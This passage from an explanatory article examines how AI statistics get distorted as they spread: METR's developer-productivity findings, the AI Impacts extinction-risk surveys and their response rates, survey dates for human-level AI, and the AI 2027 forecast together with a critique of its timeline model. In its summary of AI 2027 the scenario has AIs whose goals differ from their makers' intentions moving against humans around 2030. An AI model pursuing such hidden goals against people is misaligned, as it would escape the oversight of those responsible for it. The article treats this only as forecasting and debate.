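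Some outlets were still repeating the 19 per cent figure months after METR's follow-up. On 24 July 2026 the Chinese portal Sina published *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (新浪网, 2026), which means "AI coding causes a 19% fall in developers' efficiency". The story's summary mentioned that the developers were experienced, but presented the result as news a year after the study was published and five months after METR's new data. Some English-language blog posts even said that METR's February update had left the finding unchanged.

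Enthusiasts for AI misquoted the update too. By April 2026 people were posting that METR had found an 18 per cent boost, and *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) pointed out that METR considered the data too compromised to give a reliable figure. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* did mention the selection problem, but one of its forecasters took the smaller of the two new estimates, a speed-up of 1.04 times, as roughly a lower bound. That figure is a central estimate, and its interval extends to a 9 per cent increase in time taken.

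New data took about seven and a half months to arrive, and correcting the claim of an 18 per cent boost took less than six weeks.

| Claim | Publication | Wide spread | Correction | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers take 19 per cent longer with AI | 10 July 2025 | July 2025 | Limits stated at publication; new data on 24 February 2026 | Mixed: forecasters use the newer estimates, but Sina ran the old one as news in July 2026 |
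| METR now finds an 18 per cent boost | 24 February 2026 | By early April 2026 | Limits stated at publication; misquotation corrected on 4 April 2026 | Unclear |

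## The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance of extinction

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction comes from an opinion survey that most of the invited researchers did not answer. People who repeated the claim usually left this out, and critics responded with a figure that was even more misleading.

### The 2022 survey

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, ran the survey between June and August 2022. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group randomly divided everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, between its own survey and another team's. It then emailed about 4,271 people whose addresses it could find and received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17 per cent.

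One question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to assume that HLMI would exist one day and to divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of the 559 people who answered, 48 per cent gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10 per cent, and about a quarter gave it 0 per cent. The median probability for that outcome was 5 per cent and the mean was 14 per cent.

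AI Impacts also asked random subsets of respondents more directly about extinction. One group of 149 gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another group of 162 gave a median of 10 per cent for the chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. AI Impacts suggested that the two groups may have differed by chance, or that the more specific scenario may have seemed more believable.

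"Half" could therefore refer to the 48 per cent of the 559 people who answered the general question, or to the 162 people who answered the question about control. The median answer to the question about control was 10 per cent, so at least half of that group must have given 10 per cent or more.

### From respondents to researchers

The number spread about seven months later, largely through *The AI Dilemma*, a talk that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave in San Francisco on 9 March 2023. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, the speaker says that half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent or greater chance of extinction from our inability to control AI, then asks whether anyone would board a plane if half of its engineers gave it a 10 per cent chance of going down. The video of the talk has had 3.6 million views.

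The day before the talk, Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, had published a chart of every respondent's answer to the general question, including all the zeros, in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023). The chart shows several hundred answers, so it is harder to repeat than the sentence about a plane.

Harris and Raskin also used more careful wording in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a New York Times essay of 24 March written with Harari (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). As quoted by Stuff (2023), the essay attributed the figure to "half of those surveyed" and kept the phrase about disempowerment. On the same day, the notes for the Center for Humane Technology's podcast version of the talk began the claim with "Half of AI researchers believe". NBC's news programme was more accurate than either. In the transcript in *Video Link*, the presenter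 reports that nearly half of the researchers in a survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome "like human extinction".

A month later, Tegmark's (2023) Time essay, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, compared AI to an asteroid that half of all astronomers thought had at least a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. The essay attributes the survey figure first to "half of AI researchers" and later to "half of all AI researchers". Both sentences link to the survey's web page, which gives the 17 per cent response rate in its description of the methods. AI Impacts' list of notable citations includes five pieces in The New York Times and others in The Economist, Vox, Bloomberg and Politico.

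The most obvious change was from "respondents" to "researchers", which extended the answers of 17 per cent of the sample to a whole profession. The claim also dropped "disempowerment". Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that some respondents' comments mention catastrophes other than extinction, and that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

The comparison with a plane also makes the number seem better supported than it is. Aircraft engineers can base an estimate on tests and accident records, whereas the survey's respondents gave their best guesses in a questionnaire that AI Impacts expected to take about 15 minutes. The comparison was still in use in September 2026, when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* used it to explain p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

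### The 4 per cent rebuttal

Critics soon objected, correctly, that the figure described only the survey's respondents. Some went further and said that only 4 per cent of the researchers had answered the question, a share they calculated by dividing the 162 answers about control by the 4,271 people contacted. The article that made this argument, published on 9 May and listed in Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023), called the claim a "factoid".

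Most of the people missing from the 4 per cent figure never replied to the invitation. The rest replied, but most of them never saw this question, because AI Impacts shows many questions only to a random subset of respondents. This lets it ask about more topics without making the survey longer for anyone.

Choosing at random who sees a question is like drawing a smaller sample from the people who replied. Worried and unworried respondents have the same chance of getting it, so the result has no tendency to come out too high or too low. It is only less precise. For a share near one half, the usual 95 per cent margin of error for n answers is

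1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

The margin of error is 3.6 percentage points either way with 738 answers and 7.7 with 162, so asking fewer people roughly doubled it. The precision of an opinion poll also depends mainly on how many people answer. A national poll of 1,000 American adults reaches about 0.0004 per cent of them, and people don't generally dismiss it for that reason.

People who give up halfway are a different matter, because they choose to leave. The *FAQ* reports that 95 per cent of those who started the 2023 survey reached the end, and that on average 96 per cent of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Those figures do not cover 2022, when only 536 of the 738 respondents (73 per cent) finished, according to Grace and colleagues. The general question was meant for everyone, but 179 people did not answer it. If all of them would have given the worst outcome less than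 10 per cent, the share at 10 per cent or more would fall from 48 per cent to

(0.48 × 559) ÷ 738 ≈ 36%

That worst case is unlikely, but it shows that drop-outs could have distorted the 2022 result more than the small number of answers did.

### The people who did not reply

The 83 per cent who never responded are a bigger problem. Among everyone contacted, the share who would have given 10 per cent or more could be anywhere from about 8 per cent, if none of the non-respondents would have, to 91 per cent, if all of them would have. These figures alone cannot narrow that range, because the true share depends on whether worried researchers were more likely to reply.

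If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the others, 48 per cent of respondents would correspond to about 32 per cent of the people invited. But for the true share to be as low as 10 per cent, worried researchers would have needed to be more than eight times as likely to reply.

AI Impacts has several reasons to think that the difference was small. It wrote to researchers individually, paid them to take part (about $50 each in recent surveys) and did not mention risk in the invitation, which in 2023 described the topic as "the future of AI progress". In 2022 it tested different logos and affiliations, some of them linked to AI safety, and saw no systematic effect on the response rate. Only around 15 per cent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any.

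It also checked the answers of people who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about extinction, yet their median estimate was also 5 per cent.

This is the best evidence against a serious bias, but it supports the median better than the claim that half of researchers see a 10 per cent chance. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the share giving 10 per cent or more can change a good deal while the median stays at 5 per cent. Grace and colleagues also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities. If such people were over-represented, they raised that share. The effect is limited because only 10.3 per cent of respondents in 2023 reported a particular interest in the subject. Even if all of them gave at least 10 per cent, excluding them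 would lower that year's share on the general question from 38 to about 31 per cent.

Some evidence also suggests that opinions affected who took part. Grace reports that people in AI safety are often enthusiastic about the survey, and that a few wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because many seemed to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, objecting that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

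Nobody knows how many other researchers were like Dietterich. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents to the 2024 survey why they had not taken part, only 12 replied, and two of them mentioned concern about the consequences of such research. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the survey invitation because she dislikes unsolicited requests for work. She guessed that junior people would be over-represented, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers.

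The measured differences in response rates would bias the results in different directions. Women replied about two-thirds as often as the average and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia also replied less often, but those who did gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Some upward bias seems likely overall, but nothing suggests it is large enough that the concern is actually rare among researchers.

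Other surveys of AI researchers are only partly comparable. Baobao Zhang and co-authors surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2019, but changed the wording of many questions, and got a median probability of 2 per cent for the "extremely bad" outcome. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, 36 per cent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, but only about 5 per cent of the target population took part.

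Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 per cent of the 4,260 respondents to a larger survey from University College London saw more benefits than risks in AI. That does not contradict the AI Impacts result. In 2023, 68 per cent of Grace and colleagues' respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

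### The 2023 repeat

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues invited about 20,000 researchers from six conferences and journals, up from two, and 2,778 responded (15 per cent). They planned to ask everyone the general question and one of three questions about extinction or similar disempowerment.

| Question | Answers | Share giving at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 38% | 5% |
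| Extinction or disempowerment from advances in AI | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| The same, from advances in AI within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

Only on the question about control do at least half of respondents still give a chance of 10 per cent or more. The median there is 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the broader question above it, although the shares answering 10 per cent or more differ by just four percentage points. So many people answer either 5 or 10 per cent that the median jumps from 5 to 10 when the share at 10 per cent or more passes half. Headlines of "5 per cent" and "10 per cent" can therefore describe almost the same set of opinions.

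Dietterich complained that some questions told respondents to assume HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. This assumption does not seem to have inflated the result, since the three questions in the table without it produced higher shares than the one with it, though they also used different wording.

On the general question, the share of respondents who gave a chance of 10 per cent or more fell from 48 to 38 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent. With this many answers, the drop is unlikely to be random. The conferences added in 2023 do not explain it either, because researchers from the original two gave very similar answers to everyone else. Opinions may have changed, or much of the quarter who did not finish the 2022 survey may have been less worried. The mean was also 9 per cent in 2016, so the claim came from the most pessimistic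 of the three surveys.

News reports on the repeat survey mostly used the median rather than the claim about half of researchers. In January 2024 Semafor wrote that a majority of researchers "thought there was a 5% chance" of an existential threat, omitting the words "at least". A later Semafor story, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, originally stated that 5 per cent of AI researchers believed the technology would lead to extinction. Semafor corrected this to a median chance of 5 per cent. This was the reverse of the 2023 mistake, because it presented a moderate worry among many researchers as the firm belief of a few. The 2023 figures are no longer the latest, because AI Impacts has published results from a 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

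### Percentages and odds

Even a perfectly representative survey would be unreliable if people cannot express very small probabilities. Someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely may write "5 per cent" because it feels like a low number. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI in two ways. When it asked for a percentage, their median answer was 5 per cent. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X", after giving examples of unlikely events such as dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000), the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

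The Institute changed both the format and the examples, so the odds format alone may not explain the difference. Commenters on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about which change mattered more. One argued that the examples of rare events probably lowered people's answers. Another expected the effect to persist with hardly any examples, because people usually see odds in contexts such as lotteries. A third proposed separating the two effects by showing one group rare events as percentages and another group everyday events as odds. An employee of the Institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the staff.

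In the *FAQ*, Grace answers that a researcher who means 0.0001 per cent but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1. If 5 per cent stood for something minuscule, it is also unclear what answers of 10 or 50 per cent would mean. If reflection led people to much smaller numbers, those who had thought longest about the subject should give the lowest estimates, but their estimates are similar to other researchers' or somewhat higher.

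These replies work well against the idea that researchers rounded up, but less well against the possibility that many respondents had no definite probability in mind and made one up to suit the scale. Such respondents would have given a different answer on a different scale, even though they were not misreporting a belief of one in a million. Grace and colleagues concede that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, though they expect people with quantitative training to be less susceptible. They also found that wording had large effects elsewhere in the same survey, including on predicted dates for human-level AI.

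The Institute's results from more practised groups suggest that one in 15 million is not what people who answer 5 per cent really believe. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median probability of 3 per cent that AI would cause extinction by 2100. "Superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 0.38 per cent. The superforecasters' figure is 13 times lower than 5 per cent, but 57,000 times higher than one in 15 million. The disagreement between experts and superforecasters is large enough to matter, and a survey of AI researchers cannot settle it.

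### A version that holds up

In the 2023 survey, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. Of the researchers invited, 15 per cent took part. Saying "half of AI researchers" means assuming that the other 85 per cent would have answered in the same way.

The answers alone support a weaker claim. On the general question, 38 per cent of 2,704 respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, which is more than 1,000 researchers who had recently published at leading venues. That is enough to disprove the idea that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously. Grace gives testing this idea as a main reason for asking the question. The result does not make 10 per cent a good estimate of the danger. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in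 forecasting, and that answers this far apart cannot mostly be close to the truth.

### The four dates

The first prominent rebuttal of the slogan came two months after the talk, but it contained a mistake that lasted much longer. AI Impacts published a full explanation of the random assignment in its *FAQ* on 31 October 2025, almost two and a half years after the rebuttal. Its original survey page had mentioned that participants received random subsets of the questions, but did not give the number of answers to each.

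| Claim | Publication | Wide spread | Correction | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction | 3 August 2022 (survey results) | March and April 2023 | Response rate stated at publication; criticism by 9 May 2023; new survey on 4 January 2024 | Mixed: later reports mostly use the 5 per cent median, but Tegmark's essay still has the original wording |
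| Only 4 per cent answered the question | 9 May 2023 | 2023 | 31 October 2025 | Unclear |

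## Survey medians for the arrival of human-level AI

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys behind the extinction figures also estimate when machines will be able to do everything that people do. People usually quote 2047, the year in which the 2023 survey's combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches 50 per cent. But the date was 2116 among respondents who got a very similar question about jobs instead of tasks.

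### Tasks and jobs

Full automation of labour applies the definition of HLMI to occupations instead of tasks, so unaided machines must be able to do every job better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Grace and colleagues give these dates for a 50 per cent chance:

| Survey | HLMI (all tasks) | Full automation of labour (all jobs) |
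|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two dates in each row are between 69 and 104 years apart, although they should be close together, since a job consists largely of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but suggest some possible reasons. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the question about jobs had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, so difficult cases were fresh in their minds. Some may also have estimated when employers would actually replace their staff, although the question told them not to.

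The respondents' choices of the last jobs to be automated look odd at the end of 2026. Computing and mathematics drew the most answers, with 91, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56.

Some respondents may have misunderstood HLMI as well, so 2047 is not necessarily a more reliable answer than 2116. *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the results, called "every task" a very high bar, because it includes physical work and the machines must be both better and cheaper. Respondents who pictured something less, such as AI that can do most office work, would have given too early a date. However, another question in the survey supports the earlier date. AI Impacts asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they joined it, and projected the same pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to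 the 93 for all jobs.

### How AI Impacts calculates the date

The headline date of 2047, often called a median, is the year in which the average of all respondents' probabilities reaches 50 per cent, not the middle respondent's answer. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10 per cent chance within 5 years, 50 per cent within 20 and 90 per cent within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points to show how that person's probability rises over time, then averaged the curves' probabilities for each year.

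Suppose that five people give HLMI chances of 5, 15, 35, 95 and 100 per cent by a certain year:

(5 + 15 + 35 + 95 + 100) ÷ 5 = 50

That year becomes the headline date, although the middle person thinks HLMI will probably take longer.

The mean would be a useless summary of these forecasts because a few people entered enormous numbers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data, including answers to the question of when full automation would become as likely as not. It reports a mean answer of about 784,000 years and a median of 70 years.

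The fitted curves are a smaller problem. Grace and colleagues used gamma distributions, which have two adjustable parameters and so cannot always match all three points a respondent gave. One respondent gave an event a 90 per cent chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98 per cent. Adamczewski replaced the curves with ones that match every answer exactly, and the combined forecast barely changed.

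Other choices in the analysis moved the 50 per cent date a lot. When Adamczewski merged the questions about tasks and jobs and used the median of the curves instead of their average, it became 2073. Adamczewski had only moderate confidence that merging the questions was an improvement, and very low confidence that using the median was. The 2073 date is therefore better evidence of how much the method matters than of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive.

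### Giving people dates or probabilities

For every milestone, AI Impacts gave half of the respondents a set of future years and asked for the probability by each, and gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked how many years each would take. In 2023, the 50 per cent date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 34 years away among respondents given years and 17 years away among those given probabilities.

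The raw answers in Adamczewski's reanalysis show the same effect without any fitted curves. The median answer was 30 per cent among respondents asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years. The other half were asked when HLMI would be 50 per cent likely, and their median answer was 20 years.

Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The answers from October 2023 therefore support at least five dates for a 50 per cent chance:

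| What the date covers | Date |
|---|---|
| All tasks, from people given probabilities | 2040 |
| All tasks, both formats | 2047 |
| All tasks, from people given years | 2057 |
| Tasks and jobs merged, using the median curve | 2073 |
| All jobs, both formats | 2116 |

A journalist could choose any of them without misreporting a number.

### The same survey, news twice

AI Impacts collected the answers between 5 and 24 October 2023 and published them on 4 January 2024. In its announcement, it presented the results for tasks and jobs together and said the expected wait had fallen by one to five decades. VentureBeat's headline used only the question about tasks, and Adamczewski found that the press had reported the task date far more widely than the job date.

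The paper then took another 21 months to reach a journal, appearing in October 2025. In *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, PYMNTS reported that researchers had released the survey "this month", but the answers were two years old and predated reasoning models such as o1 and R1. PYMNTS also called it the largest survey of AI experts to date, which was no longer true. In its FAQ of 31 October, AI Impacts mentioned the newer University College London survey, which was 53 per cent larger.

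Other surveys have had similar delays. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports answers that Baobao Zhang and co-authors collected in late 2019. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a median date of around 2040 to 2050 for a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence. They had surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, but the paper reached a preprint server only in August 2025. Someone who found it there could easily mistake a survey more than twelve years old for new confirmation of the 2047 figure.

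Quoting an old survey is harmless if the reader is told when it was conducted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still gives a median of 2047, but it also gives the year of the survey and warns that the wording of the question substantially affects the results.

By then AI Impacts had run a newer survey of 1,580 researchers, in December 2024, but had not published the results. On 30 July 2025 Katja Grace replied to a forum question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk 2025), that they should be out soon, and three months later the FAQ still listed them as "coming soon!" They appeared in about September 2026, some 21 months after the researchers had answered. So 2047 is no longer the most recent forecast in this series, and the new one is probably earlier, since AI Impacts included "sooner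 than we thought" in the title of the new results. The website calls the 2024 survey the largest at the time, although the 2023 survey on the same page had 2,778 respondents.

### Milestones that AI has already reached

Nobody can yet score the forecasts for HLMI, but the 2023 survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. Researchers gave all but six of the tasks at least an even chance within ten years. (The preprint put the exceptions at four and then listed six, and the journal version has the right number.)

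The forecasts for mathematics were much too slow. Researchers expected AI to take 22 years, until 2045, to prove theorems worthy of the top journals, and 27 years, until 2050, to solve a Millennium Prize problem. The second milestone took three years, with the Navier–Stokes result of September 2026. AI was also used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem, in November. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

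Researchers expected AI to win the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, among other tasks, within ten years, so by 2033 at the latest. AI that can settle prize problems is well beyond that level.

The 2024 survey was no better on this point. According to Todd, the median date for solving a Millennium-type problem was about 2054. If that figure is comparable with the earlier one, researchers had made their forecast four years later, even though the Navier–Stokes proof was less than two years away. The survey's results came out at about the same time as the proof. A separate panel of experts in 2025 was deeply split. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them gave AI an 81 per cent chance (presumably at least 81) of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 per cent (presumably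 at most 30).

Researchers were more accurate about programming. They gave AI a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and the same chance of being able to download and fine-tune a language model without help by then. Given the generous definition of "feasible", both were almost certainly feasible by the end of 2026. A two-year error is well within the uncertainty of such a forecast.

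These early arrivals don't justify bringing every date in the survey forward by two decades. Researchers put wiring a new house 17 years away, and a proof about prime numbers is weak evidence of when a robot will manage it. HLMI requires both, so its date depends on whichever task takes longest. But AI that can do research could speed up work on robots. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Even if they are right, that milestone alone would not meet the definition of HLMI.

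### Who was too slow and who was too fast

Epoch AI reviewed predictions for 2025 from 421 people. Most had come to the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of its organiser, AI Digest, and half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. This makes them very different from the conference authors in the AI Impacts surveys.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
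|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The group also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", which OpenAI did. Overall, the forecasters predicted test scores well, but they underestimated how fast revenue and biological risk would grow and overestimated how fast public concern would.

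Those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts cannot show which group is right about HLMI. The two groups can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how strongly a high score indicates that AI can replace human workers.

Todd's review, published on 24 October 2026, covers the previous 18 months and more kinds of forecasters. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders slightly overestimated it, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

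This conclusion suits the reviewer, Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But Todd's own forecasts were also wrong. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. The AI Digest group had forecast the 2025 score almost exactly, several months before Todd's prediction. A survey's accuracy can therefore depend more on which people it reaches than on whether they count as experts.

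Eighteen months is also a short and unusual period. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, and that Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old and new trends. The faster trend continued, so several of Todd's misses may largely reflect one mistaken assumption. If other forecasters made the same assumption, their misses are not independent evidence that they always underestimate progress, and they could overestimate it if progress slows.

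### What a survey median can still tell a reader

The change from one survey to the next is more informative than the date itself. AI Impacts asked about HLMI in almost the same words each time, so any quirks in the questions should affect each survey similarly. The date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Researchers changed their minds in the year after ChatGPT came out, since even the question format that yields later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

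When Adamczewski merges the questions about tasks and jobs, the middle half of respondents give chances between 1 and 60 per cent for 2048. Answers this varied make it misleading to say either that AI researchers expect human-level AI in the 2040s or that they think it is a long way off. Adamczewski recommends quoting two points instead of a single year, and suggests a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and 80 per cent by 2103. Quoting two points is sound advice, but these two depend on merging questions that respondents answered very differently.

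2047 is a weak date to plan around. The forecasts for mathematics suggest that researchers underestimate how fast AI improves, and the gap between tasks and jobs suggests that many had no settled idea of what they were predicting. In the FAQ, Grace recommends treating the survey's forecasts as rough estimates and a reason for closer study. Even taken at face value, the 2023 forecast gives a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027, so preparing only for 2047 leaves out the possibility of a much earlier arrival.

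### The four dates

Adamczewski's reanalysis came out eleven months after the 2023 results, and the next survey about 32 months after them.

| Claim | Publication | Wide spread | Correction | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 | 4 January 2024 | January 2024, and again in October 2025 | Job date and framing effect stated at publication; reanalysis on 16 December 2024; newer survey in about September 2026 | Mixed: PYMNTS presented it as new in October 2025, while the April 2026 review gives the survey's year |
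| AI will need 27 years to solve a Millennium Prize problem | January 2024 | No single date | September 2026, by the event itself | Todd, by October 2026; otherwise too early to tell |

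## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's, by early 2028. Many readers took the title as the authors' forecast, although the authors' median dates were already later. The forecasters moved those dates even later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. Comparing the dates takes care because the forecasters disagree with each other and have changed the milestone they forecast. Unlike survey medians, which pool thousands of brief answers, these dates come from a few people who publish their reasoning and code, which allowed outsiders to find mistakes in both.

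### A story set in 2027

The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and was known for a 2021 blog post that anticipated much of what AI did over the following years. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, summarises it in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, and they pass human level in the middle of that year. China steals the leading American model, and both countries cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Machines do most of the economy's work by about 2029. If their goals differ from what their makers intended, they could move against humans as early as 2030.

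Alexander subtitled the post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". While the group was writing, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI research starts to accelerate itself, moved from 2027 to 2028. The group kept 2027 because it was still his mode, the single most likely year, and because rewriting the story would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one in five chance that events would move at least that fast.

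The group also published a technical appendix, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, 30 times faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human research engineer. Jurkovic's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. Lifland's 80 per cent range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

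*Comments on AI 2027* includes an objection from a reader who found the title very odd because, by the authors' own medians, their warning would "be falsified immediately before it is needed". Lifland replied accurately that 2027 was roughly the mode for each author of the timelines forecast, but the reader had foreseen the problem well. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, and a video about the scenario later drew millions of views, but probably few of those people read the table of medians in an appendix.

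The story's details are much less likely than its date. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the group tried to choose the most likely course for the big questions, but also had to fill in specifics it thought improbable. The group gave the goals the AIs end up with in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

### From 15 minutes to a working year

The simpler of the two methods in the appendix extends a trend that METR published in March 2025. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent success. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 but about every three and a half months since 2024, though the faster rate was based on few data points.

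To turn this into a date, a forecaster has to choose a doubling time and a horizon long enough to count as full automation. Suppose the requirement is one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 13 doublings away:

15 minutes × 2^13 ≈ 2,050 hours

Counting from March 2025, the long-run doubling time of seven months and the four months that Kokotajlo adopted in April 2026 give

13 × 7 months = 91 months, or October 2032

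13 × 4 months = 52 months, or July 2029

Cutting the doubling time by three months brings the date forward by more than three years, because the reduction applies to every doubling. The required horizon is just as uncertain. Jurkovic set it at six weeks of work and Lifland at ten years, with an 80 per cent range from one month to 1,200 years. Going from six weeks to ten years takes about six more doublings.

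Lifland and Jurkovic used a starting doubling time of 4.5 months. They also gave a probability of 45 and 40 per cent respectively to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Thirteen doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^13) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 34 months

instead of 58.5, which moves the date from early 2030 to about the end of 2027. Finally, they assumed that AI would speed up AI research along the way, which shortened every version of the forecast further.

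### A physicist reads the code

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, published a long examination of this model, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its strongest objection was to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the curve reaches any horizon before the end of 2028. A Reddit user had started the simulation at a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

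Some of the other problems were in the presentation. Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared a graph of "AI 2027's prediction" that new AI models appeared to fit, but the forecasting model had not produced that graph. The appendix described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, yet the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding those dates elsewhere in the appendix. Running the forecasting model backwards also implied that AI research was already about 66 per cent faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 per cent.

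titotal then drew six curves that could each be said to fit METR's data, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. They put superhuman coding anywhere from less than a year away to never.

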